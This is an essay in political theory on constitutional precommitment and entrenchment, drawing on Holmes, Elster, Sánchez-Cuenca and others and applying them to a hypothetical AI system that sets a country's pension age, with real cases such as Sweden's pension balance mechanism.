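Holmes contributed another chapter to the same 1988 volume, on what he calls gag rules, by which people agree not to discuss or decide some question together. A family that knows it will never agree about religion may keep the subject out of dinner conversation so that its members can go on eating together. A country can do something similar by forbidding its legislature to establish a church. Catholics and Protestants who would fight over the true faith can then sit in the same chamber and decide about roads. Consani summarises the idea as the claim that public life can benefit from leaving out extremely controversial issues.

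The American Bill of Rights is easy to read this way. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1943 that its purpose was to "withdraw certain subjects from the vicissitudes of political controversy", a passage Holmes quotes near the start of his chapter on precommitment.

But keeping a question off the agenda usually helps those who benefit from the status quo. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives had rules for setting aside petitions against slavery without debate. The rules spared northern and southern members a quarrel, but the burden fell on enslaved people, who had no vote. The peace did not last long, because opponents of slavery sent more petitions in protest. A ban on an established church is easier to defend, because each believer gives up the chance to impose a faith on others in return for protection from having one imposed on them.

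Consani objects that if Holmes judges a democracy by its results, he would have to call a technocracy or a monarchy democratic as long as it protected rights and welfare. This objection has some force against gag rules, which could in principle take one subject after another away from voters for the sake of good results. It has much less force against his argument about procedure, because a people ruled by benevolent experts might be well off but would still be unable to make decisions together.

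### Does a procedure bind anyone?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that Holmes is describing precommitment at all. János Kis sets out the dispute in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). Ulysses had himself tied up to prevent one particular act, but a community that adopts majority voting prevents no particular act, since any decision the vote produces is valid. Waldron calls adopting such a rule a "procedural pre-decision".

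If Waldron is right, Holmes has a good argument for having procedures, but it doesn't justify binding a people to a particular result. The chess comparison supports Waldron, because the rules of chess allow either player to win.

Kis replies that Waldron's point would hold only if all procedures were equally likely to produce good decisions, and they are not. The three citizens also illustrate this. Whichever two plans they vote on first, the remaining plan beats the winner. A rule that always puts the existing plan to the vote last would therefore keep it in force, regardless of its merits.

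So a procedure can prevent decisions without naming them, and people may choose one partly for that reason. Their choice is still quite different from Ulysses's. They expect a careful lawmaking procedure to stop more bad laws than good ones, but they cannot list the laws it will stop, and they have not decided in advance against any particular law that a later majority might propose.

Sánchez-Cuenca finds a different gap in Holmes's argument. A democracy needs some rules, but it doesn't follow that it needs these particular ones, or that they should be hard to change. Many electoral systems are possible, and the argument doesn't explain why each generation shouldn't choose its own by an ordinary vote. The comparison with chess doesn't help, because nobody gets richer when the rules of chess change, so those rules don't need protection against amendment. A change in the electoral law helps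 some parties and hurts others, so if changes were effortless, some coalition would always have a reason to make one, and politics would never move beyond choosing the rules. For Sánchez-Cuenca, this instability is the reason to entrench a constitution, and it doesn't depend on Holmes's comparison.

Rothwell repeats an old joke that an Athenian who spent three months abroad would not recognise the city when he came back, because Athens had passed so many laws in the meantime. Frequent change is a nuisance in any law, but it is worse in the rules for making laws, because the losers in one vote can then try to change the rules before the next.

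This reasoning doesn't cover everything people put into constitutions. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes committing to a rule from being committed by what the rule says. He imagines a religious government that writes Sunday closing into the constitution. The rule doesn't constrain that government, which never meant to let shops open on Sundays, but because it is hard to change, it constrains the next government, which may disagree. The religious government has used democratic procedures to protect its preferred outcome from later democratic decisions. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks commitments that make democracy work are easy to justify, but those that shield outcomes from it are "hard to swallow".

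His main real-world example is the proposed balanced budget amendment to the American constitution. It won 56 per cent of the votes in the House of Representatives in 1982, short of the two thirds it needed, and failed again in 1995. Congress can make laws while running a deficit, so the amendment would not have given it any new power to decide. It would have imposed one side's answer to a question on which economists disagree. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* similarly treats entrenched economic policy as more problematic than guarantees of the democratic process.

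The line is not always clear. Sánchez-Cuenca himself quotes Madison at the Philadelphia Convention, worrying that the poor would one day outnumber the comfortable and "secretly sigh for a more equal distribution" of life's blessings. A second chamber is part of the rules of the game, but Madison saw the Senate as an answer to this danger and hoped it would preserve the existing distribution of property.

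One way to tell the cases apart is by what the losers can do next. People who want more redistribution can try to win the Senate too, though that may be slow, and then pass their law by ordinary means. A balanced-budget amendment would take borrowing out of ordinary politics, because even with majorities in both chambers they could not borrow until they had changed the constitution or found an exception in it.

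Holmes's argument therefore justifies making the rules for deciding harder to change than the decisions themselves, but it doesn't establish how much harder. The three citizens needed a rule that would last until the end of the vote. In a parliament, a rule against changing the electoral law in the year before an election might largely serve the same purpose. Jefferson could reasonably ask why anything more is necessary.

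### Which AI systems the argument supports

Suppose the country with the pension law also has an AI system that keeps the electoral register and counts votes according to published rules. This is fixed-rule delegation, and it serves the kind of procedure Holmes had in mind. Losing parties can't rewrite the rules after the count, and voters can use the result to choose any policy they like. But Holmes defends settled procedures, and human officials have long run elections under them. The case for using an AI system instead would have to rest on something else, such as fewer mistakes or less partisanship.

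If the same system also draws constituency boundaries and is told to make them fair, the delegation becomes standard-applying. The same votes can elect different candidates under different maps, so the system's choice of map can be harmful even though drawing it is part of the electoral procedure.

The effect of an AI check on budgets depends largely on what happens after the check. A system that adds up the government's plans and publishes the likely deficit helps members of parliament decide, and leaves parliament free to borrow as much as it wants. A system that blocks any budget with a deficit above some limit would be a balanced-budget amendment with a new enforcer. Sánchez-Cuenca also notes that politicians have many accounting tricks for hiding a deficit. A system that detected these tricks would make the limit harder to evade, which wouldn't help those who object to the limit itself.

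An AI system that keeps public debate in order may come closest to creating a new power. Kis points out that deliberation needs rules about what counts as a proposal, who may submit one, what stages it must pass and when the discussion ends. He thinks a community of millions is too large for anything but informal, open-ended debate. Perhaps a system could sort a million submissions into a few dozen distinct proposals and show each proposal's supporters the strongest objections to it. An electorate might then argue a question through in stages, as a legislature does. By accepting limits on when and how they spoke, people would gain an ability that Kis thinks they cannot have, so the limits would be an enabling constraint in the full sense.

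It would also give the system a good deal of influence. With the three citizens, the order of voting alone decided which plan won, and a system that merges proposals and sets the order of votes could steer much larger decisions. The safest version would follow a published rule for ordering votes and let people contest how it grouped their proposals. But merging a million submissions without any judgement is probably impossible, so some of this influence would remain.

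The system that fixes the pension age, by contrast, adds nothing to the people's ability to make decisions, because Parliament could already set the pension age before the system existed. For twenty years it takes one decision away from ordinary majorities. The members who want a lower age for manual workers have met every requirement under the rules of the game, and they still can't enact their policy. In Sánchez-Cuenca's terms, the law looks like a commitment that shields an outcome.

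Defenders of the pension law might cite Bodin and argue that it gives the country the power to make a promise workers trust. This is a fair argument, and it makes the law enabling in a limited sense. But it is the argument from time inconsistency again, so the same conditions apply even if we call the law enabling. The law might be exempt from them if the country could not govern itself without such a law.

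They might also say the law works as a gag rule: Parliament no longer spends every other session on pensions, so it has time for schools and hospitals. But almost any delegation saves time. Sánchez-Cuenca remarks that handing a legal problem to a lawyer isn't a commitment, because the client can take the case back whenever she likes. Parliament could likewise let the AI system set the pension age every year and keep the right to overrule it by a simple majority. In most years members would leave the matter alone and have just as much time for schools. The two-thirds rule makes a difference only in years when a majority wants to spend time on pensions.

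A reasonable answer is that if a simple majority can reopen the question, pressure groups will keep campaigning and members will never be free of it, whereas a firm rule may persuade the campaigners to stop. This seems most convincing for quarrels that threaten to stop people from deciding anything else, as religious quarrels have sometimes done. Disputes over pensions can be bitter, but parliaments can usually still pass other laws in the meantime. The rule also doesn't seem to have worked as a gag in the invented country, where the parties fought the last election over it and campaigners now also demand the repeal of the two-thirds rule.

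The argument from attention also has no natural stopping point. Taking pensions off the agenda leaves more time for taxes, and taking taxes off it leaves more time for schools. A people that kept doing this would eventually have no questions left to spend its attention on. Somebody has to decide which questions the people should keep, and that decision needs a basis other than saving time.

*A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) suggests a way to defend the pension law even if it enables nothing. González-Ricoy argues that the rights that make up democracy, such as the right to vote, are democratic because of their content, regardless of how a country adopted them. Postwar Japan's electoral law is his example of a democratic law with undemocratic origins. Other rights, such as environmental or privacy rights, are democratic if the people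 adopted them democratically. If we extend his distinction from rights to institutions, an AI system that counted some citizens' votes twice would be undemocratic even if a referendum approved it, while a pension system might be democratic simply because the people voted for it.

That defence depends entirely on the founding vote, but the electorate changes. In Jefferson's imaginary society, 10,675 people turn 21 every year, so by the twelfth year about a third of the adults would have come of age since the vote. If adult life lasted sixty years, the share would be about a fifth.

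## Who binds whom: Elster's later doubts

If the pension law is democratic because the people voted for it, it matters whether it binds the same people who voted. Ulysses clearly bound himself, since he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Elster noticed in 1979 that the idea of a society binding "itself" was open to dispute, but he used it anyway, then retracted most of it over the next three decades.

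### How the retraction came about

Elster describes *Ulises revisitado* as partly an exercise in self-criticism. He says he had taken constitutional self-binding more seriously than it deserved, and he faults his earlier work for treating a society as if it were one large individual. The article appeared in Spanish in the Colombian journal *Análisis Político*. It cites a 1995 book and lists as forthcoming a volume on addiction that came out in 1999, so he wrote it between those years.

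Elster gives much of the credit for his doubts to his friend and mentor Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian, who had objected that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this goes too far, but that it is probably nearer the truth than the view that constitution-making is about self-binding.

Elster opens the part on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) with almost the same sentence as the earlier article, so the book seems to have grown out of it. In a passage that Rothwell quotes, Elster separates two faults in his old comparison. Constitutions may bind other people, and they may not have the power to bind anyone, since nothing outside a society can hold it to its commitments. These faults are independent, because a constitution could bind firmly and still be one group's way of binding another.

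In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, a *Texas Law Review* article, Elster (2003) turned to the concept of precommitment itself. The article separates the reasons for precommitment from the techniques, and strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. It also discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a decision made in a cold moment to prevent decisions in hot ones.

Three years later, in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2006) accepted some responsibility for the idea that constitutions are acts of self-binding and said he had become sceptical of it. He also drew a distinction that his earlier work lacked. A legislature that writes the rules for future legislatures can bind "itself" in a loose sense because the institution continues to exist, whereas a convention that meets only to write a constitution dissolves afterwards and so cannot be bound by it.

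### Majorities that tie up other people

Elster's clearest case comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was sitting, and in September he summoned a regiment from Flanders. Both moves set off risings in Paris that became turning points of the revolution. With these events in mind, the assembly wrote a rule into its constitution of September 1791 that forbade the executive to bring any regiment within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature unless the legislature requested it or agreed. The king had no part in that decision. Elster notes that the constitution gave him a veto over laws, but he had no veto over the constitution itself.

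Few people would call the troop rule a precommitment, because the two sides are easy to tell apart. They are harder to tell apart when an elected assembly entrenches something in the people's name. Suppose a simple majority of a constituent assembly writes property rights into the constitution and requires a two-thirds majority to change them later. Elster gives several reasons to doubt that this is the self-restraint by the community that it appears to be.

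The first is that some members voted against it. Emmanuel Sieyès, a leading figure in the French assembly, held that once a majority has decided, its opinion becomes the general will. The assembly took this seriously enough to keep no record of how many members had voted each way, so the minutes do not show the losing side. Elster cannot accept the doctrine and sees only a majority binding a minority.

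The majority in a constitutional assembly may also represent only a minority of the population. When only men who own property can vote, their delegates can foresee that others will gain the vote, and can write protections for property into the constitution before that happens. Elster quotes the historian Thornton Anderson, who interprets the American founders this way. In Anderson's view, they expected future majorities to lack property and bound their descendants to a rigid system to restrain those majorities.

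Even universal suffrage does not remove the difficulty. In Elster's last variation, 51 per cent of the assembly favour strong property rights but fear that the public will soon turn against them. An ordinary statute would then be repealed, so they use their 51 per cent to write the policy into the constitution, where it takes 67 per cent to remove it.

If a 51 per cent majority passes a policy and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal it, the policy is safe as long as 34 per cent support it. It can lose a third of its original supporters and survive, even though it could not have passed under a two-thirds rule. Elster notes a similar asymmetry in real constitutions, which assemblies usually adopt by simple majority but make harder than that to amend.

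Ulysses and the 51 per cent both fear a later decision. Ulysses feared his own, because he expected that he would beg to be untied, whereas the 51 per cent expect to want the same things later but be outvoted. If they were sure of keeping both their opinion and their majority, they would have much less use for the two-thirds rule.

Seip's remark has exceptions, though, and some involve very powerful people. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, agrees that American creditors and their allies put the clause protecting contracts into the constitution to hold off debtors. But a government that binds itself to repay its loans can borrow more cheaply, much as Bodin's king could, and Holmes says it is making a bid "to become a Siren". It gives up the option of default for its own advantage, and would have reason to do so even without pressure from debtors.

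Holmes calls Elster's original analogy abortive because he thinks a people has no will until it has rules for deciding, whereas Ulysses could already give orders before anyone tied him up. Elster's own doubt is whether those who adopt a constitution mean to restrain themselves. Holmes's objection does not apply to a long-established democracy holding a referendum on pensions, because it already has rules for deciding. Elster's still applies fully, since the voters may not mean to restrain themselves.

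### Were the founders calm?

The old picture of Peter sober binding Peter drunk requires founders who are calm when they write the constitution. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, found that European and North American countries almost always wrote their constitutions in the wake of a crisis. He counts eight kinds of trigger, including revolution, defeat in war, regime collapse and the fear of regime collapse. France adopted its 1958 constitution while threatened by a military rebellion. The clearest exception he knows is Sweden, which adopted a new constitution in 1974 without a crisis, after two commissions had worked for almost two decades.

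People in a crisis are not necessarily acting from passion, and they may think harder than usual because a great deal is at stake. But the pattern means that nobody can assume the earlier decision was the clear-headed one. In the pension story, the later decision may well have been more clear-headed. A country that votes to take pensions away from parliament has quite possibly just had a bad scare over its finances, whereas the members in the twelfth year have had time to study the figures.

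Constitution-makers are supposed to legislate for everyone and for an indefinite future, but they also have short-term interests, both their own and those of the people who sent them. As a remedy, Elster considers a rule that nothing they decide can take effect for, say, ten years. They would then know less about which side of each rule they would end up on, and would have less reason to slant it. He calls the idea utopian and probably undesirable on other grounds, because people tend to want a new constitution when they cannot wait.

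For pensions, the remedy might make things worse. It relies on people not knowing where they will stand in ten years, but they know how old they will be. A ten-year delay would exempt everyone who retires in the meantime and leave the cost to younger people.

Elster also concludes that framers may well guard against sudden passions, but not against permanent ones. His example is Bulgaria, where feeling against the Turkish minority was so strong that firm constitutional protection for minorities would have been valuable, but the assembly that would have had to write it shared the feeling. Bulgaria's 1991 constitution gave minorities the weakest protection of any of the new constitutions in Eastern Europe, and Elster attributes much of the protection it did give to pressure from the Council of Europe.

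Outsiders sometimes impose constitutional constraints on a people. American occupation forces wrote Japan's constitution of 1946, and the Western powers pressed a decentralised structure on West Germany in 1949 to keep German nationalism from returning. Elster doesn't count these constraints as self-binding, whether or not they benefited the people they bound.

### Effects, motives and merits

Elster distinguishes three uses of the idea of precommitment. The functional use concerns whether an institution restrains political actors in a beneficial way, regardless of who set it up or why. The explanatory use concerns whether the people who voted for the institution meant to restrict their own freedom of action and that of others who would later be in their position. The normative use concerns whether a country ought to adopt some new restraint.

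An institution can pass the functional test and fail the explanatory one. As far as Elster knows, nobody has ever defended a delay in amending a constitution as a cure for present bias, but a delay may still cure it. Likewise, framers did not adopt supermajorities to prevent cycles in majority voting. Yet Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff have proved that, under fairly weak restrictions on people's preferences, no cycle can arise if a proposal needs 64 per cent of the vote to win.

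The proof would not help the three citizens who voted in circles over their shared fund, because each of their majorities is two out of three, or 67 per cent. A high threshold can also leave a group with no winner. Elster thinks this would be a serious problem for something like an annual budget, which has no existing arrangement to fall back on, but a much smaller one for a constitution, where the existing arrangement can continue.

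Elster himself had slipped from one use to the other. When he described periodic elections as a way for voters to bind themselves, he treated a possible benefit of the institution as the reason it existed. This was embarrassing because one aim of *Ulysses and the Sirens* was to discredit that kind of explanation. In *Ulysses Unbound*, as Rothwell quotes him, he says that "obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." The reason voters cannot recall their representatives at will surely has more to do with what politicians want.

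He thinks the slip had some value. A benefit that played no part in creating an institution may explain why people keep it, and the reasons people give for having two chambers of parliament have changed in this way. Suppose, similarly, that a party pushed the pension law through for its own ends, and that workers then came to rely on it and saved more. By the twelfth year there might be a good case for keeping it, though nobody had bound himself by adopting it.

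The real case closest to the pension vote comes from Norway. Some people in the government opposed looking for oil north of the 62nd parallel, arguing that politicians would be unable to resist immediately extracting any oil found there. They lost the argument but turned out to be right. Later, one of the parties proposed a constitutional amendment to set aside oil revenue above a certain level for future pensions, but that also failed. The amendment's declared purpose was the welfare of future generations, but Elster thinks the more important motive was to win older people's votes.

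The amendment might have been a good one. Under the normative use, its supporters would have had to show that the money needed protecting and that the protection belonged in the constitution rather than in ordinary law. The motive behind the amendment doesn't settle either point, though it weakens any claim that Norwegians would have been binding themselves.

### What he still accepts

Elster did not entirely give up the idea of self-binding. He calls the Hungarian constituent assembly's creation of a powerful constitutional court in 1989 and 1990 an explicit act of self-binding, because the court could strike down parliament's laws. In 1991, by contrast, Romania's assembly made it possible to overturn its constitutional court's decisions. Elster also counts the Czech parliament's 1992 decision to stop the government from interfering with the central bank as self-binding. A government comes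 from the parliamentary majority, so a majority that limits the government's power is limiting its own leaders.

These cases fit the distinction he drew in 2006, because in each a legislature made rules that would bind a later one. But Seip's objection still partly applies. A parliament chosen under communist rule passed the law that founded the Hungarian court in October 1989, and free elections replaced that parliament the following spring. Parliament had bound itself as an institution, but the people bound by the law were no longer those who had passed it. Members who foresee such a defeat have good reason to want a court that can restrain the winners.

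Elster later argued that a person may be divided, but some part of him is in charge and can plan for the rest, while society has no such part. Educated elites used to claim this role and saw it as their job to curb the majority's passions. But no group has an inherent right to speak for everyone's long-term interest, and Elster thinks those who claim it are usually opportunistic and hypocritical. He therefore ranks stability as a country's most important reason to bind itself, followed by overcoming time inconsistency and then restraining passion, which is the main reason for a person to bind himself.

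This helps the defenders of the pension law in one way, because it leaves intact their better argument, which was always about workers' expectations. But that argument is about the law's benefits, and the defenders can no longer claim the authority that Ulysses had over himself.

### A people that exists over time

One reply is that Elster wrongly identifies the self with the individuals alive on a particular day. The American constitutional scholar Jed Rubenfeld argues in *Freedom and Time* (2001) that a people can govern itself only over time. Someone who acted solely on what she wanted at each moment could never bring up a child or finish a book, and would hardly be freer for it. Rubenfeld thinks nations similarly govern themselves by making commitments and living up to them across generations, even when a majority would rather not. He therefore regards a constitution as part of democracy,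 not a limit on it.

This answers the objection about the child who was five when the pension vote was held. She belongs to the people that made the commitment, just as Americans today belong to the people that ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, which promised everyone the equal protection of the laws. Nobody thinks that promise lapsed when the last person who voted for it died.

The reply is weaker for the citizens who voted no. A woman of forty who keeps a promise she made at twenty did once agree to it, but the 49 per cent in Elster's assembly never agreed. Treating the people as extended over time doesn't make the decision theirs. In *Constitutionalism, the Workplace, and the Scope of Democracy*, González Ricoy argues more generally that theories of precommitment, like the other main defences of constitutional limits, fail to deal with disagreement and so fall back on treating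 society as a single organism with shared interests.

It is also unclear which decision the lasting people should honor, since the majority in the twelfth year belongs to it as much as the founding majority did. A later majority may be breaking a commitment or revising a plan that has stopped making sense, and a theory of self-government should provide a way to tell which. Equal protection is arguably a commitment by which a nation defines itself, but it is hard to believe the same of a method for setting the pension age.

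Rothwell's view is more radical. She thinks that Elster, his critics and most of his defenders wrongly assume that a real commitment must be chosen by the person it binds. In her view, commitments come from the way the natural world is and from human social practices, and whether people have them is largely outside their control. People can choose whether to complete a commitment, break it or undo it. According to Rothwell, Elster's real mistake was to treat the conditions under which it is rational for a person to bind himself as limits on what commitment can be.

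This view has some merit. Children inherit a citizenship, a legal system and a share in a national debt without agreeing to them, and it seems natural to say that these commit them. On this account, the objection that constitutions bind people other than their framers loses its force, because being bound by others is an ordinary way of being committed.

But Rothwell's account settles what "commitment" means without answering the political question of whether a people still governs itself. If choice has no bearing on whether a people is committed, then Japan under a constitution written by its occupiers was as committed as Sweden after its two decades of deliberation. Answering the political question requires telling those cases apart, and her concept of commitment isn't designed to do that. She allows that choice may still matter for arguments about good or desirable government, and the argument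 over the pension law is one of those.

### A majority that expects to lose

The 51 per cent could do everything with an AI system that they could do with a constitutional clause. A government that expects to lose the next election could hand an area of policy to a system, choose the system's objective, and require a two-thirds majority to change that objective. If the voters then replaced the government, the old policy would still be in place.

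Governments have long tried something similar by filling the courts with friendly judges. But judges retire, change their minds and surprise those who appointed them, and eventually a new government chooses their replacements. An AI system that later majorities may not retrain or replace would create no vacancies, so the founding majority's choice would remain in place indefinitely.

A law that delegates decisions to an AI system could disguise one side binding its opponents as self-binding, especially if it leaves much for the system to decide. If the law sets a formula for adding months to the pension age, everyone can read it, and the opposition can work out before the vote who would gain. If the law tells the system to share the cost "fairly", people of every party may vote for the word. Whoever then trains and tests the system has a large say in what "fairly" means, and could settle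 it in favour of one side without amending the law. Open-ended delegation doesn't provide even a phrase to argue about. The greater the system's discretion, the more it matters who controlled its design and whether their opponents took part.

The least objectionable reading of the pension law is that the voters were binding their politicians, who kept losing their nerve before elections. That would not be self-binding, but it would be acceptable, since a self-governing people has authority over its officials. By the twelfth year, however, the law also restrains the voters, who have just backed a lower pension age for manual workers.

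The vote counts as self-binding only if its supporters feared their own weakness and expected that they too would be glad to see the increase put off as an election drew near. If they feared instead that other people would one day outvote them, they were in the position of the 51 per cent.

They must also have been voting about their own pensions. People who have already retired lose nothing when the pension age goes up. Suppose 30 of every 100 voters are retired, and the law wins the support of 28 of them and 32 of the other 70. It passes with 60 per cent of the vote, although the people whose pension age it will set voted against it by 38 to 32. The same could happen between occupations, if office workers who expect a long and healthy old age outvote builders who don't.

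Those who voted against the law did not bind themselves, whatever the majority's motives. If passing the law had required the same two-thirds vote as repealing it, at most a third of the voters would have been bound against their will, and a narrow majority that expected to lose could not have passed it alone.

Finally, the people who bound themselves must still be in the electorate, and by the twelfth year a fifth to a third of the adults are new. If 60 per cent voted for the law, supporters and opponents die at the same rate, and nobody changes their mind, the original supporters will make up 40 to 48 per cent of the electorate. To remain a majority, they would have needed 63 to 75 per cent of the original vote.

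## What holds a people to its decision: law, formulas and independent bodies

Even if the pension vote had been self-binding, with the same people voting and living under the result, something would still have to hold them to it. Ulysses' crew tied him to a mast and could not hear him, but the invented country has only a law. The people this law restrains also elect the parliament that writes the laws, pays the judges and funds the police.

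Thomas Hobbes thought no ruler could escape this difficulty. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that whoever can make and repeal laws can free himself from any that trouble him, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". The legal scholar Daryl Levinson, in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), finds this logic simple and still compelling, but far from decisive.

Elster similarly argues that a society has no outside party to hold it to its decisions, except international bodies with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund. By contrast, a person who inherits a fortune and fears wasting it can buy a certificate that the bank will refuse to cash for a year. In a society, even a constitutional clause that forbids its own amendment leaves people free to act outside the constitution.

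International bodies can also be weak at enforcing rules, because they are often made up of the states they are supposed to restrain. In the 1990s Germany pressed for automatic fines on countries in the planned currency union whose deficits exceeded 3 per cent of national income. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that in December 1996 ministers made the fines a political decision instead, which he thought made the threat much less credible. In November 2003 the finance ministers put the deficit proceedings against France and Germany on hold.

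Strict constitutional limits can also backfire. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat on the committee that drafted France's constitution of 1848 and wanted to make orderly change easy. Tocqueville thought the French should be treated like lunatics who are left unbound for fear that restraint will enrage them. The finished constitution barred the president from a second consecutive term and required three quarters of the assembly to approve any amendment. In July 1851, deputies voted 446 to 278 to revise it, but this 62 per cent majority was too small. That December the president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, seized power by force. The amendment rule had blocked his legal route to a second consecutive term, though he might have seized power anyway.

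In countries with a long constitutional tradition, politicians may leave the constitution alone because they expect voters to punish tampering. Elster accepts that such conventions restrain people, but he leaves them out of his list of precommitment devices because nobody creates them on purpose and how they evolve is poorly understood. Formal rules can fail without them. When India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution, which was legal.

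### Why the powerful comply

Lawyers usually answer Hobbes by pointing to the courts. Levinson objects that this doesn't explain why officials who control money and guns obey judges, who control neither. A popular president who believes that a war or a bank rescue is vital could ignore the judges. Some presidents have broken constitutional rules in such emergencies, and Levinson asks why they don't do so routinely.

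He starts with James Madison, who expected written rights to fail whenever a determined majority opposed them. Madison predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment. Madison hoped instead to give power to people who would have their own reasons to use it as the constitution intended.

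The standard historical example is England after the revolution of 1688. The legal scholar David Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, summarises the account by the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast. English and French kings had seized wealth and repudiated debts, so lenders charged them higher interest than they charged wealthy subjects. After 1688 only Parliament could authorise taxes, and it represented commercial interests that would not tolerate attacks on property. Judges kept their posts as long as they behaved well, so they could rule against the Crown. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates later fell steeply. The French monarchy made no such change and ended in bankruptcy.

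On this account, the king's promise held because the people who could enforce it stood to lose if he broke it, and that incentive mattered more than the wording of any law. But the economic historians Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, longer than this account suggests.

Law also doubts that the settlement solved Hobbes's problem. The settlement moved the problem from the Crown to Parliament, which can repeal anything it enacts. He wrote in 2005 that Parliament could not bind itself to stay in the European Union, and Britain left in 2020.

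Levinson finds two requirements in Madison's plan. The people who receive power must have interests that match the constitution's aims, and the arrangement that gives them power must be hard to overturn. Madison had dismissed rules about what to decide as mere parchment, but he never explained why rules about who decides would last longer. Levinson argues that they do. Part of the reason is probably that a party that loses a vote on pensions knows what it has lost, whereas a party that abolishes the voting rules cannot tell how the change will affect it over the next twenty years, when it may be in opposition and need those rules.

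Interests may not fully explain why people comply. In a reply to Levinson, Josh Chafetz argues that some people also comply because they feel morally obliged to live by what the community has decided. That sense of obligation would help the pension law only as long as people regarded the law as the community's decision, and by the twelfth year many would not.

The law also sets an outcome, so fear of losing a useful procedure does little to protect it. It needs the support of citizens who gain from keeping it, such as younger taxpayers and workers who have planned their savings around it. If they are less organised than the people who want to retire early, the law's survival will depend mostly on a two-thirds rule.

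### Three trade-offs

Sánchez-Cuenca describes three ways commitments tend to defeat themselves. One is that the conditions that make a commitment hard to break also make it hard to adopt. A country with a divided legislature and a weak executive could keep a detailed law in force for decades, but it would struggle to pass one. A country with a strong government and a united legislature can pass and repeal the law with equal ease.

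A people can get round this by adopting a rule by simple majority and requiring a larger one for repeal, as the pension law does. It can also act in exceptional times, when a crisis or the end of a dictatorship makes wide agreement possible for a few months. But later citizens are then bound by a commitment whose strength came from circumstances they did not live through.

Governments also tend to commit themselves when they are already under pressure, and may then commit to the wrong thing. The political scientist Adam Przeworski says that real governments, unlike Ulysses, have already heard the Sirens when they bind themselves. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a government that wants to stop subsidising loss-making mines. If it binds itself to end the subsidies before the miners organise, society gains. If it waits until they are fighting in the streets, it can calm them only by promising more subsidies,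 and they will believe the promise only if it binds itself to pay. He doesn't think this always happens, since a government may learn from an earlier lapse and act in time. Still, a pension law passed during an angry election campaign could easily entrench early retirement for whichever occupation protested most.

The last trade-off is the most serious for any plan to delegate decisions. A delegate that always follows its government's current wishes cannot bind that government, so the appointment is credible only if the delegate can refuse orders. But a delegate that can refuse orders to break the plan can also refuse to carry it out and pursue its own purposes, just as a state strong enough to protect property is strong enough to confiscate it.

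Sánchez-Cuenca takes some of his evidence from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. He says that its president, Karl Blessing, brought on a recession in 1966 that tripled unemployment, and that the bank's measures led to the fall of Chancellor Ludwig Erhard that year and of Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in 1982. A delegate with real autonomy also acquires an interest in keeping it. Sánchez-Cuenca reports suspicions that the bank demanded very strict entry conditions for the European currency in the hope that too few countries would meet them, which would have preserved its power.

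Partial autonomy can soften the trade-off. In 1930, members of the US Congress each protected their local industries and together produced a disastrous tariff law. In 1934 Congress let the president negotiate tariffs down, but by no more than half, for three years at a time, and only after public notice. A Democratic congressman assured his colleagues they could always take the power back, while a Republican complained that Congress was abdicating. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks both were wrong, because the president gained some real freedom and Congress kept real control. Congress tightened and loosened the terms for decades afterwards. A three-year grant would be little use for pensions, which workers plan for long in advance.

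### Formulas

A formula seems to avoid the risk that delegates will pursue their own ambitions. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at the same fixed rate every year, and he liked to say that a computer could replace the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. No country has tried this. The Federal Reserve came closest between 1979 and 1982, when it prioritized money supply targets. It then dropped the approach, partly because new kinds of bank account had disrupted the relationship between money and spending. Friedman complained that the Fed had never followed his rule properly, but in 2003 he told the *Financial Times* that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success and that he would no longer push it as hard.

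Legislatures have tried formulas for deficits. In the United States, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set falling deficit targets that would reach zero in 1991. If Congress missed a target, automatic spending cuts would follow. The Comptroller General, the head of Congress's auditing office, would make the final decision on the size of the cuts. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in July 1986 because Congress could not give the power to execute the law to an official it could remove. In 1987 Congress gave the decision to the president's budget office and postponed the balanced-budget target to 1993.

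Sánchez-Cuenca lists the law's other weaknesses. It exempted some of the most important programmes, allowed small misses of its targets and left room for accounting tricks. Above all, Congress could repeal it the same way it had passed it, which he says it did in 1990. By then, meeting the targets required cuts so deep that neither party would accept them. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

Sweden provides the closest real counterpart to the invented pension law. Five parties of the left and right agreed on a new public pension system in the 1990s, and in 2001 parliament added a mechanism to keep it solvent without further votes. Each year officials calculate

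balance ratio = (value of future contributions + buffer funds) / pensions owed

If the ratio is below 1, the index that normally raises pensions in line with wages is multiplied by it, and pensions grow more slowly or shrink until the system is back in balance.

The financial crisis of 2008 reduced the value of the buffer funds, and the ratio was 0.9672. Pensions would have fallen by about 4.5 per cent in 2010, an election year. In 2009 parliament changed the definition to count the buffer funds at their average value over three years instead of their value at the end of the last year. This raised the ratio to 0.9826 and reduced the cut to 3 per cent. The government also reduced pensioners' taxes.

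It is hard to say whether this was a lapse. A three-year average is arguably a better measure, since share prices on one day in December are poor evidence of whether a pension system can pay its debts over fifty years. But parliament noticed this only when the original measure was about to cut pensions. Averaging also only postponed part of the loss, and pensions fell by another 4.3 per cent in 2011. The mechanism remains in force. Although an ordinary majority could have abolished it at any time, the formula imposed two cuts in a row on a large group of voters, which few governments would have proposed.

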